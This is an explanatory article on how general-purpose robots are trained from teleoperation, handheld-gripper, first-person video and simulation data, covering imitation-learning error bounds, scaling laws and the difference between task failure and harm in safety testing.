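# Training Data and Safety Testing for General-Purpose Robots

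## How does a general-purpose robot learn to act?

General-purpose robots carry out many different physical tasks, in places no engineer has prepared, for people who ask in ordinary language. They are a form of embodied AI, which senses the physical world and acts in it through a body such as an arm, a humanoid or a car. These robots learn from recordings of physical tasks, which someone has to make. They need a lot of this data because homes, objects and requests vary so much, and that variety also makes the robots hard to test for safety.

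Most robots at work today are simpler than general-purpose robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A typical one stands behind a fence and repeats a motion an engineer programmed for that spot. The part always arrives in the same place, and people stay out while the arm moves. Factories keep some of this arrangement for humanoids. In a ten-month pilot at BMW, a humanoid positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, and the carmaker added safety barriers and partitions.

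An engineer cannot program a robot's motions in advance for tidying an unfamiliar kitchen without knowing which drawer and dishes it will handle, or which object on the counter is the drying rack. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a robot built by their company, Physical Intelligence, with a pair of arms on a mobile base. They sent it into homes that were absent from its training data and told it to close the cabinets, put things in the drawer, wipe up a spill and put the dishes in the sink. It worked for 10 to 15 minutes at a stretch.

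### Copying what people did

A general-purpose robot uses a policy instead of programmed motions. A policy is a learned function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next movements. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the Californian company Figure lists the inputs and outputs for its humanoid. The inputs are images from cameras in the head and palms, signals from touch sensors in the fingertips, and readings of the body's own position. The outputs are commands for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. Such a policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process of setting them.

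Fernando Flores makes training data for Encord, a San Francisco startup. He can spend eight hours a day steering robot arms to pour the same cup of coffee and empty it back into the pot, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. At one instant in such a recording, the camera image might show the pot tilted over the mug, while the joint sensors give the angles of the arm and the instruction is "pour the coffee". The training program feeds all this to the policy, which predicts the next movement, such as a 3-degree turn of the wrist. If the operator actually turned it 5 degrees, the program calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the difference, and changes them all slightly. It then repeats the process with another instant. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes this method, usually called behaviour cloning,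 in which a model learns to mimic examples produced by an expert.

The simplest measure of the gap, which *HyperVLA* (2025) sets out, is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded movement. In the invented example above that is (3 − 5)², or 4. Squared error has a weakness, though. If half the operators reached to the left of a milk carton and half to the right, the prediction with the smallest average error runs straight through the carton. A policy can avoid this by giving a probability to each possible movement, so that left and right both score well and the middle scores badly. The training objective is then to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. Black and colleagues write it like this:

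$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell\right)\right]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples drawn from it.
- $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$: the camera images together with the positions of the robot's joints.
- $\ell$ is the instruction in words.
- $a_{t:t+H}$ is the recorded sequence of movements that starts at time $t$ and covers a horizon of $H$ steps. Roboticists call it an action chunk.
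- $\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that sequence after receiving that observation and that instruction. (For continuous movements it is a probability density.)
- $\max_\theta$ means: find the parameter values that make the average as large as possible.

The logarithm heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something a person actually did. Raising the probability of a recorded movement from 0.2 to 0.3 increases its log-likelihood by about 0.4, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.002 reduces it by 4.6. Squared error is the special case in which the probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around a single prediction. The formula is still standard, and *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives it in almost the same symbols. Many recent models are instead trained with a related loss called flow matching, which teaches the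 network to turn random noise, step by step, into movements like the recorded ones.

A small error puts the arm somewhere slightly different from anything in the recordings, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the errors build on each other. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field by Kadam and Parsa (2026), explains that predicting a chunk of movements at once reduces this compounding. Chunks also help a large network that computes only a few times a second to control a robot that needs tens of commands a second.

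The objective measures only how closely the policy's actions resemble the recordings, not whether the coffee ended up in the mug or anybody got burnt. What the policy learns therefore depends heavily on which recordings are used. Flores deletes his attempts when he spills, so a policy trained only on what he keeps would have few examples of how a spill begins or what to do about one. Some newer methods do use failed attempts. Kadam and Parsa describe systems that label each attempt, or each movement within it, with how well it went, so that the policy can learn from a bad pour without imitating it.

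### Where the recordings come from

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no comparable stock of robot recordings exists, so developers draw on four main sources.

The oldest of these is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through the task, as Flores does. The recording contains the camera images and exact movements of the same robot that will later do the job, so the data doesn't have to be adapted to a different body. Teleoperation is expensive because every hour takes a robot, an operator and a place to work. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts even a low-cost station at about $20,000, and Encord charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of data. Fifty people took twelve months to collect the 350 hours in DROID, a well-known public dataset. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work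 clumsy, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of what they record is useful.

Handheld grippers, which engineers call UMIs (universal manipulation interfaces), let people record training data without a robot. A person does a task in a kitchen, shop or factory using an instrumented gripper with a camera attached. The recording shows how the gripper moved and what was in front of it. The Chinese company Xiaomi (2026) gathered 100,000 hours of data this way, from more than 1,700 kinds of setting. However, the recordings contain no robot joint angles, and a human arm can put the gripper where a robot's arm cannot reach. *EgoLive* (2026) adds that the devices usually match one type of robot hand, which limits their use for others.

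First-person video, from cameras that people wear while they cook, clean or work, is cheaper still. Egocentric-100K, a dataset in Ma and colleagues' comparison, holds 100,405 hours from 14,228 factory workers, nearly 290 times as much as DROID. Figure collects footage through a phone app and wearable cameras. According to company figures in Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, more than 86,000 people take part each week and add about 35 minutes of video every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. Video shows which objects people handle, how they hold them and in what order they work. It mostly lacks movements that a robot could execute, as *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out, and it does not capture force or the firmness of a grip. Developers fill part of the gap by estimating the hand's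 pose in each frame and converting it into the nearest movement of a robot gripper, and the policy then trains on those estimates as if they were measurements.

Once engineers have built a virtual world, robots can train in it without people or physical hardware, and the software tracks the exact position of every object. Robots in simulation usually learn by trial and error, with a score for success, and less by copying. Figure trained the controller for its humanoid's balance and walking entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments in parallel. Handling objects is harder to learn this way. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes a virtual robot that learned to hammer a nail with a grip that would probably fail in reality, partly because the simulator modeled friction inaccurately.

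### Pre-training, post-training and VLAs

Developers combine these sources in two stages. They first pre-train the model broadly on the largest dataset available, then post-train it on a smaller set to fit it to a particular robot, to instructions or to tasks. According to Ma and colleagues, pre-training benefits from coverage, meaning as many scenes, objects and kinds of handling as possible, while post-training depends on alignment, meaning images and movements that match the robot. On this view, a source that is poor for one stage can be good for the other. Xiaomi, for example, pre-trained its model on the 100,000 hours from handheld grippers, with descriptions that another AI model wrote automatically. For post-training, the company added more than 7,200 hours that it had recorded with real robots in real homes, along with public robot data and some gripper recordings that people had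 labelled by hand.

A robot foundation model is a large policy trained across many tasks and places, and often on several robot bodies. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers build a VLA by extending a vision-language model to output movements. The vision-language model has already learned from images and text on the web and can, for example, pick out the drying rack in a photograph. Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* explains one popular method, which is to reassign the least-used entries in the model's vocabulary to represent movements. Training on demonstrations then works much like training on text, because the model still predicts the next entry in a sequence, though some entries now represent movements of the robot's arm.

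In the first training phase of π0.5, the kitchen-cleaning model, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as fixed robot arms, laboratory recordings and captioned web images. Only about 400 hours of data came from mobile robots in real homes. When someone gives the finished model a request like "put away the dishes", it first produces a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts a chunk of movements from the camera images, the joint positions and that subtask. It doesn't use the original request directly in the second step. If a user says "put away the dishes, but keep the knives where the children can't get at them" and the subtask is "pick up the knife", the model predicts the arm's movements without the warning about the children.

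Not every robot foundation model is a VLA in this sense. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), Figure trained its September 2026 model, Helix 2.5, from random parameters on the company's human-behaviour data, whereas its predecessor was built from a vision-language model.

### Task failure and harm

Helix 2.5 also shows how developers measure success. Figure sent its robots into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds, and by its own count 237 of 420 attempts succeeded. A folded towel passed only if its four corners were within an inch of each other and the robot finished within three minutes. Any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety counted as a failure. This is a fair way to measure competence, but it counts a badly folded towel the same as a dangerous lunge, so the 183 failures don't show how often anyone was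 at risk.

The task failure rate is how often a robot fails at the job, and the harm rate is how often it hurts someone or damages something. A robot that drops a towel on the floor has failed without harming anyone. If it puts a cup of hot tea on the coffee table as asked, but within reach of a toddler, it has succeeded at the job and the child may still end up in hospital. Some failures are also harmful, and the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit, lists failures ranging from freezing up to breaking something fragile to colliding with a person. But its main worry is models that do well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm in use. It argues that ordinary failures will get fixed because customers won't buy a robot that keeps making them. In the examples above, an owner would see every dropped towel and complain, but the robot might leave tea on the low table a hundred times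 before a child is there to reach for it.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is right for the real use. In the tea example, suppose the specification requires the robot to keep the cup upright, move its hand below a set speed and put the cup within five centimetres of the spot the user named. The robot that served the toddler would meet all of these measurable requirements. The specification is at fault because it leaves out who can reach the table. To find that omission, somebody has to look at how families live or how children get scalded. The developer could then add a rule about children, or restrict the robot's operational design domain (the stated conditions in which it is meant to work) to homes without them.

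Verification and validation are both harder with a learned policy, because no engineer writes down what it should do in each situation. The closest thing to a specification is the recordings it was trained on. A developer can verify that the policy copies people well by checking that it accurately predicts the movements in recordings held back from training. This doesn't validate the behavior being copied, because an operator in an empty test kitchen can put a hot cup anywhere without hurting anyone. The safety requirement for a fenced robot arm can be stated in one sentence, such as "The arm must not hit a person who enters its workspace." For "tidy the kitchen", somebody first has to decide where the knives go and what the robot should do about a pan that is still hot.

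## Why are internet data and simulation not enough?

A recipe can tell a cook to stir the sauce until it thickens, and the cook works out how hard to push the spoon. A robot has to learn that from its training data. The internet has a huge amount of writing about cooking and plenty of video of people doing it, but hardly any of this comes with the commands that move a robot's joints. Simulation supplies those commands, but its physics is only approximate.

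### What video leaves out

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video. Many of the videos show people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he explains that a robot can't simply copy them because video is flat, so software has to estimate where the hand and the cup were in three dimensions. The software can follow a hand approximately, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

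Even a perfect reconstruction would describe a human body. A person picks up an egg by wrapping soft fingers around it, whereas many robots press on it with two flat jaws, so they need a different grip and force. The robotics company Figure argues, in a passage Rodney Brooks quotes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so knowledge can pass directly from everyday video to the robot. That knowledge may help the robot decide where to stand and how to reach, but not how hard to squeeze.

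Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks touch is the main thing missing. He points to an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some nerve endings there detect the tiny vibrations an object makes as it starts to slip.

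The woman eventually lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. So the experiment shows that fingertip touch makes handling objects much faster and more reliable, but it doesn't show how well a robot could handle them without it.

Brooks also argues that learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because people already knew how to record those signals and play them back to someone far away. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and speech-recognition systems start from sound processed in similar ways. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. Brooks concludes that companies collecting only video are collecting the wrong data, and that video alone can't teach dexterity. He is more hopeful about experiments like one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where researchers attach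 a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove. The wearer does tasks using the robot hand, and the recording pairs each finger movement with what the sensors measured.

Some later evidence is more encouraging. Figure's Helix 02 does use fingertip sensors. Yang reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Nvidia added more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to its robot training. Nvidia says this improved success rates by more than 50% on tasks such as unscrewing bottle caps and using a syringe. Video can therefore improve dexterity, but this result doesn't test Brooks's claim that video won't be enough by itself.

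### How small errors add up

Suppose somebody solved all these problems and had perfect recordings of a robot doing a task correctly. A robot that learned from them would still drift away from what they show. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the expert's demonstrations cover, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability $e$. Their bound is:

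$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost over the whole task, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. Over $T$ steps, the chance that the policy makes at least one mistake is at most $Te$. After that mistake, the robot may be in a situation no demonstration covers, so it could get every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to $T$. The extra term is the product of these two bounds.

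For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of a first mistake is at most 10%, and the bound is an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 bad steps per attempt. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average would be only 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and Bagnell gave an example of a task that reaches it.

The robot needs advice about the situations it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) that collects this advice. For a coffee-pouring robot, it would work like this:

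1. Train a policy on the operator's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy pour, and record every situation it reaches, including the ones where the pot has tilted too far.
3. Ask the operator what movement they would have made in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again on everything, and repeat.

For a policy with a low error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, the bound becomes:

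$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe$$

Now $e$ is the error rate in those situations, and $u$ is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Say the operator can always get the pot level again within five steps, so $u$ is about 5. With the same error rate as before, the bound is 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5 bad steps instead of 10, and it grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. But if the first mistake is to drop the pot, the expert can't recover either, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before.

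When a robot's policy goes wrong, developers can let a person take over and then train the policy on the correction. This is easier than asking someone to specify the right joint movements at thousands of paused moments. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses recordings of such corrections. Because people hesitate and take detours while correcting a robot, the method gives more weight to movements that reduce the number of steps left in the task. It reached 91% success on precise handling tasks after a few rounds.

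Later theory has made the problem look milder in some settings and worse in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the total error of plain behaviour cloning can also grow only in proportion to the task's length, $T$, if it uses the logarithmic training objective that robot developers often use. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the policy can match the expert exactly, and that one set of parameters handles every step. In the paper's experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, making the task longer didn't make the cloned policy worse.

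A policy can exactly copy a demonstrated action if it chooses from a fixed list, such as the legal moves in chess. But a joint angle can take any value in a range, so the copy is always off by some amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system's physics would make small disturbances die away. In an invented example where each step multiplies the error by 1.1, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre grows to almost 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

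The proof uses two machines that the learner can't distinguish by studying the demonstrations. The reactions that steady one destabilize the other, so any policy that copies the expert closely will go wrong on one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than every trained policy.

The proof applies to policies that respond to each situation in one smooth, predictable way, perhaps with some fixed random noise. Simchowitz and his colleagues found that more complicated policies could avoid the problem, such as those that predict movements in chunks or generate them from random noise. If the physics itself is unstable, as in balancing a broom on your palm, changing the policy isn't enough, and the demonstrations have to cover a wide enough range of situations.

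A demonstrator can create that spread on purpose. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) added small random disturbances to the expert's movements during recording, so that the data also included the expert's corrections. They proved that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially without repeatedly querying the expert, as DAgger does. In one simulated walking task, adding noise worked about as well as DAgger-style methods, and in another it was more reliable.

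Compounding errors are still a practical problem for robot models. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs as brittle when they learn only from successes, because a minor slip soon grows into a failure the robot can't recover from. *ContextFlow* (2026) compares two models with an expert across 50 attempts at a pick-and-place task. The models had similar errors for the first 30 steps. After that, error grew noticeably more in the model that predicts movements one after another than in the flow-matching model. Unfamiliar arrangements of objects made the errors worse.

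Compounding error also limits how much additional internet video could help. A video of a skilled cook doesn't show the mistakes a particular robot will make, because those depend on the robot's policy and body. To record the right corrections, somebody has to run that robot, or a simulation of it, and let it make small mistakes.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg has a memorable way of comparing robot data with the data behind chatbots. A person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. His essay credits the estimate to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the working, but round numbers give a similar answer for text alone. Assume 15 trillion tokens of text (tokens are the words and pieces of words a language model processes), three-quarters of a word per token, and a person who reads 240 words a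 minute without ever stopping to sleep:

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{240} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{10}\ \text{minutes} \approx 89{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Counting every token as a whole word gives about 119,000 years. The largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of recordings and took somewhat less than a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much data as ChatGPT. He adds in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight more hours of data.

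A year has about 8,766 hours, so it is easy to convert the sizes of other datasets between hours and years. According to Understanding AI, ABC-130K is the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has gathered far more data from machines that sort parcels in warehouses.

| Dataset | Hours | Played non-stop | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 15 days | Teleoperated robot arms |
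| ABC-130K | 3,500 | 5 months | Robots doing tasks |
| Xiaomi's gripper data | 100,000 | 11 years | People using handheld grippers |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 11 years | First-person video of factory workers |
| Ambi Robotics | about 193,000 | 22 years | Robots sorting parcels |
| YouTube | about 307 million | 35,000 years | Videos of every kind |

Half a million hours would be 57 years. Collection has also become much faster since Goldberg made his comparison. The data company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from people doing chores, or 18 years' worth. At Figure's claimed rate of 50,000 hours a day, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 48 years. Micro1's head of robotics data, who sells the data, told Yang that robots probably need "billions of hours". One billion hours is 114,000 years.

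Most of this new material is video of people, though, so it has the gaps described above and can't simply be counted as robot data. Ravi Rajalingam, whose company Objectways hires people to film themselves, told Yang that only about half of the footage they submit is usable.

Reading time is also an odd measure of how much a model can learn. If everyone read twice as fast, the gap would halve without any change in the text. In one second, a person reads four words, while a robot records several camera images and the position of every joint. But a day of repeatedly pouring coffee contains much less variety than a day of reading. A VLA also trains on web images, so it doesn't need robot data to learn what a mug looks like.

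Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models did, because physical work is more complex. Nobody has established how many hours of robot data are as useful for training as a trillion words of text, so the 100,000-year figure can't be used to predict when general-purpose robots will arrive. It does show how little recorded robot data existed in 2025. Researchers will have to find out by experiment how much robots improve as the amount of data grows.

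### Walking is easier to simulate than hammering

Simulation could in principle produce years of robot data overnight, and for walking it already does. Figure says it got years of simulated walking practice in a few hours. Understanding AI describes a model from the startup Skild that trained for the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator. The model could control a real four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half.

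Walking suits this kind of training because a program can score each attempt by how far the robot got and whether it stayed upright. Hammering a nail is harder to score. A virtual robot that moves at random may make millions of attempts without driving the nail in, so it may learn nothing if it is rewarded only for success. Engineers call a reward of this kind a sparse reward. In the 2017 hammer experiment, which also produced the awkward grip, the robot couldn't learn from a sparse reward. The researchers then gave it smaller rewards for progress, and it learned in 50 hours. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and ended up with a better technique.

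The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in reality. Goldberg attributes it to details of contact that are very difficult to measure. When a gripper closes on a cup, the cup and the gripper's pads bend slightly, and the friction between them depends on microscopic roughness and changes as they slide. Cloth can fold in countless ways, and every fold touches others. Liquids and foods such as rice are also hard to simulate accurately. Even if a simulation looks perfectly realistic, a robot trained in it may learn a grip that drops a real cup.

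Simulation may not solve Brooks's problem. The program can read off the force at every point of contact, but it calculates those forces from the same approximate model of friction and bending, so a robot that learned to rely on them could be learning from inaccurate touch data.

### Training without any real robot data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, tried to close the gap by varying its simulations. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes 5,704 hours of simulated robot data from 94,200 virtual environments. A program with access to every object's position planned the movements, without human demonstrations, and the researchers kept the successful attempts. They varied the lighting, surface textures, friction and camera positions, and added noise to the movements much as Zhang and colleagues recommend. When the program dropped an object, it tried again, so the data included recoveries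 from mistakes. The simulations cost $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, compared with up to $1,000 for an hour from Encord.

The researchers then tested the trained model, MolmoBot, on a real robot arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. The test was zero-shot in that MolmoBot had never trained on real robot data or on these rooms, although it had practised the same kinds of task in simulation. It had to put objects into bowls, boxes and other containers, and succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials. A version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data succeeded in 39.2%.

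Ai2 measured these results itself, and better data may not explain the whole lead. The researchers also trained a model with the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on the simulated data. It scored 46.5%, far below MolmoBot, so a good part of MolmoBot's success seems to come from its design and training method.

Doors were much harder. A model trained only to open doors succeeded in 77.7% of its attempts in simulation. On real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. The drop is large, though there were only nine trials and hardware faults interfered with them.

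Ai2 says the method works only for objects and tasks that a simulator can represent accurately, so the experiment used only rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides. Fitting a peg into a hole, handling cloth or rope, and pouring liquids remain unsolved. The researchers also expect that reliable real-world use may require data from the place where the robot will work, along with recordings of the robot's failures and of people stepping in to correct it, the kind of corrections DAgger was designed to collect.

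Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, told Understanding AI that it was a bet that "large amounts of diversity in simulation" could overcome the gap. If a robot has practised with hundreds of slippery and sticky surfaces, a real tabletop should be one more variation. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, similarly argues that a model which learns to adapt to enough simulated places and robot bodies will also adapt to real ones. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic.

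Variety should help most when the simulator has the right kind of physics and only values such as friction are uncertain. If a real cup's friction lies within the range the robot practised on, the robot can learn to cope with it. But if the simulator can't represent how a wet towel clings to itself, varying the friction won't add that behaviour. In Ai2's tests, increasing the number of virtual environments while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000 made the robot hardly any better at picking things up. The researchers suggest that differences in the shapes of objects and in how the robot handles them matter more than differences in scenery. They don't expect simulation to replace real recordings entirely, but hope it will let people concentrate on recording the tasks that are hard to simulate.

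## How does performance grow with more data?

Robots improve as they train on more data, but each improvement tends to require more data than the last. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of data might help about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Researchers have looked for formulas for this pattern so that developers can estimate how good a robot will become before paying people to record another million hours.

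### What a power law predicts

The usual candidate is a power law. For a robot that fails in a fraction $F$ of its attempts after training on an amount of data $D$, it looks like this:

$$F = k\,D^{-a}$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall failure rate, and the exponent $a$ sets how quickly that rate falls as data grows. Multiplying the data by a given factor always divides the failure rate by the same amount. If $a$ is 0.5, four times as much data halves the failure rate. A robot that fails 40% of the time after 100 hours of data would fail 20% of the time after 400 hours, 10% after 1,600 and 5% after 6,400. The first halving takes 300 extra hours and the third takes 4,800.

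These results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the line can be extended to predict performance with more data. This worked well for language models, whose errors in predicting text fell along such lines as developers added data, parameters and computing power. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports the same kind of law for models that learn by imitation, but the numbers in the law depend heavily on the task and the design of the network. Researchers therefore can't simply apply an exponent measured on one robot model to another.

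The formula also implies that enough data would eliminate failure. A real robot may always fail some of the time, because extra recordings won't help it see into a cupboard that its camera can't reach. Researchers can add a constant to the formula for errors that no amount of data removes, but they can't estimate it well until the curve starts to flatten.

### New places matter more than repetition

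In an influential early test on real robots, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked what kind of data a developer should add. Their paper, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, concentrates on two tasks: pouring water from a bottle into a mug, and putting a computer mouse on its mat. People recorded the demonstrations with handheld grippers in three arrangements:

- 32 different bottles or mice, all in one place
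- the same bottle or mouse in 32 different places
- 32 places, each with its own bottle or mouse

The researchers collected 120 demonstrations for each object or place. They trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or places, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations. They tested each policy in 40 trials with objects or places not in its training data. A tester gave up to three points for each step of the task, and the total was scaled so that a perfect run scored 1. The researchers picked the policy for each trial at random to reduce the effect of the tester's expectations.

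Policies trained on eight objects scored above 0.8 with new objects, and those trained on 32 scored above 0.9. New places were harder than new objects. In all three arrangements, the gap between the score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training objects or places.

Recording more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped improving performance. In the third arrangement, training on a quarter of the demonstrations worked about as well as training on all of them. In another test, with more than 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations. This is probably because a policy trained in one kitchen can rely on details such as the colour of the counter, and more recordings of the same counter won't correct that. Hu and colleagues recommend recording about 50 demonstrations in each place before moving to another.

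The researchers tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. In tests in eight places, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of attempts with towels and 90% with chargers. The places and objects were new to the policies, but each policy had trained on demonstrations of its one task.

The policies also benefited from data not recorded for robots, because their vision component had already been trained on a large collection of images. When the researchers started that component from random parameters instead, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Data from 32 places was therefore enough to teach a robot to pour only because of this earlier training on images.

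Some kinds of variety make learning harder. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation* reports that operators differ in their habits and in how fast they move, and that these differences can make a policy harder to train. Correcting for differences in speed improved performance by 15%, as much as the researchers would have expected from 2.5 times the pre-training data. A developer would therefore want recordings from many kitchens, but not necessarily from operators who work at different speeds.

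### Tests with thousands of hours

Four companies have since tested whether much larger datasets improve robot foundation models. Each pre-trained versions of a model on different amounts of data, post-trained them and compared them on real robots. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's experiment with bottle caps and syringes, and *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Robbyant's LingBot-VLA. Generalist AI described its model in a 2025 company post, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. The fourth model is Xiaomi's.

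| Model | Pre-training data | Amounts compared | Real-robot test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | First-person video | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | 5 tasks, about 20 trials of each | Completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| LingBot-VLA | Teleoperation of nine kinds of robot | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | 25 tasks on three kinds of robot | Success rose steadily |
| GEN-0 | Recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces | Parts of a 270,000-hour dataset | Blind comparisons, number of trials not stated | Success rose |
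| Xiaomi | Handheld grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | 4 tasks, number of trials not stated | Success rose from 53% to 75% |

These kinds of data all helped, which is encouraging given how different they are. But the developers were testing their own models, and a company that sells robots or robot software has little reason to publish an experiment in which more data made no difference.

EgoScale's completion score gives credit for partly finished tasks. In card sorting, for example, the robot gets 0.5 for lifting one card from the pack and 1 only for placing it cleanly in the right holder, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean 71% of attempts succeeded. Each model had also trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of the task (20 for rolling up a shirt), so the experiment measures how much the video added to those demonstrations, not zero-shot performance. For each amount of video, EgoScale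 trained two models and gave each about ten trials per task, or roughly 100 trials in all.

LingBot-VLA kept improving on all three kinds of robot up to 20,000 hours of data, with no sign of levelling off. But even the best version completed only about 17% of its attempts on a benchmark of 100 tasks, with 130 demonstrations of each task for post-training and 15 trials per task on each robot. π0.5 completed 13%. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 succeeded 14% of the time on one robot and only 3% to 6% on the others. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to its pre-training, which included a lot of data from the robot it did well on. An hour of data from the robot a model will control may therefore help more than an hour from a different one.

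Generalist AI gives the most explicit formula:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$L$ is the model's error in predicting the next movement after post-training, $D$ is the number of recordings in pre-training, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are numbers fitted to the results. The company uses the formula to estimate, for example, how well a model would predict movements in clothes handling after training on a billion recordings. It found that prediction improved with more pre-training data on all 16 sets of tasks. Success on real robots also improved, but the power law describes only prediction error.

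Generalist AI also concludes that quality and variety matter more than volume. Its published comparison covers eight datasets, and the best and worst differ by less than 5% in prediction error on tasks that need dexterity. The comparison doesn't give the datasets' sizes, so a reader can't tell how much extra data would make up for lower quality.

Xiaomi used only about 20,000 of its 100,000 hours of data to test the effect of more data, because its computing power was limited. It pre-trained four versions of a five-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of this subset. A fifth version was trained on images and text but had no pre-training on movements. Xiaomi gave all five the same post-training, then tested them on putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The post-training had covered these tasks, but not the places or particular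 objects used in the tests.

The version without pre-training on movements succeeded in 26% of attempts and never completed the shoe task. Pre-training on about 2,500 hours of data, an eighth of the total, raised overall success to 53%, and using all of the data raised it to 75%. The last doubling, from about 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6 percentage points. Xiaomi reasonably calls this a sign that more data will keep helping, but the first 2,500 hours added 27 points, more than the 22 added by the next 17,500.

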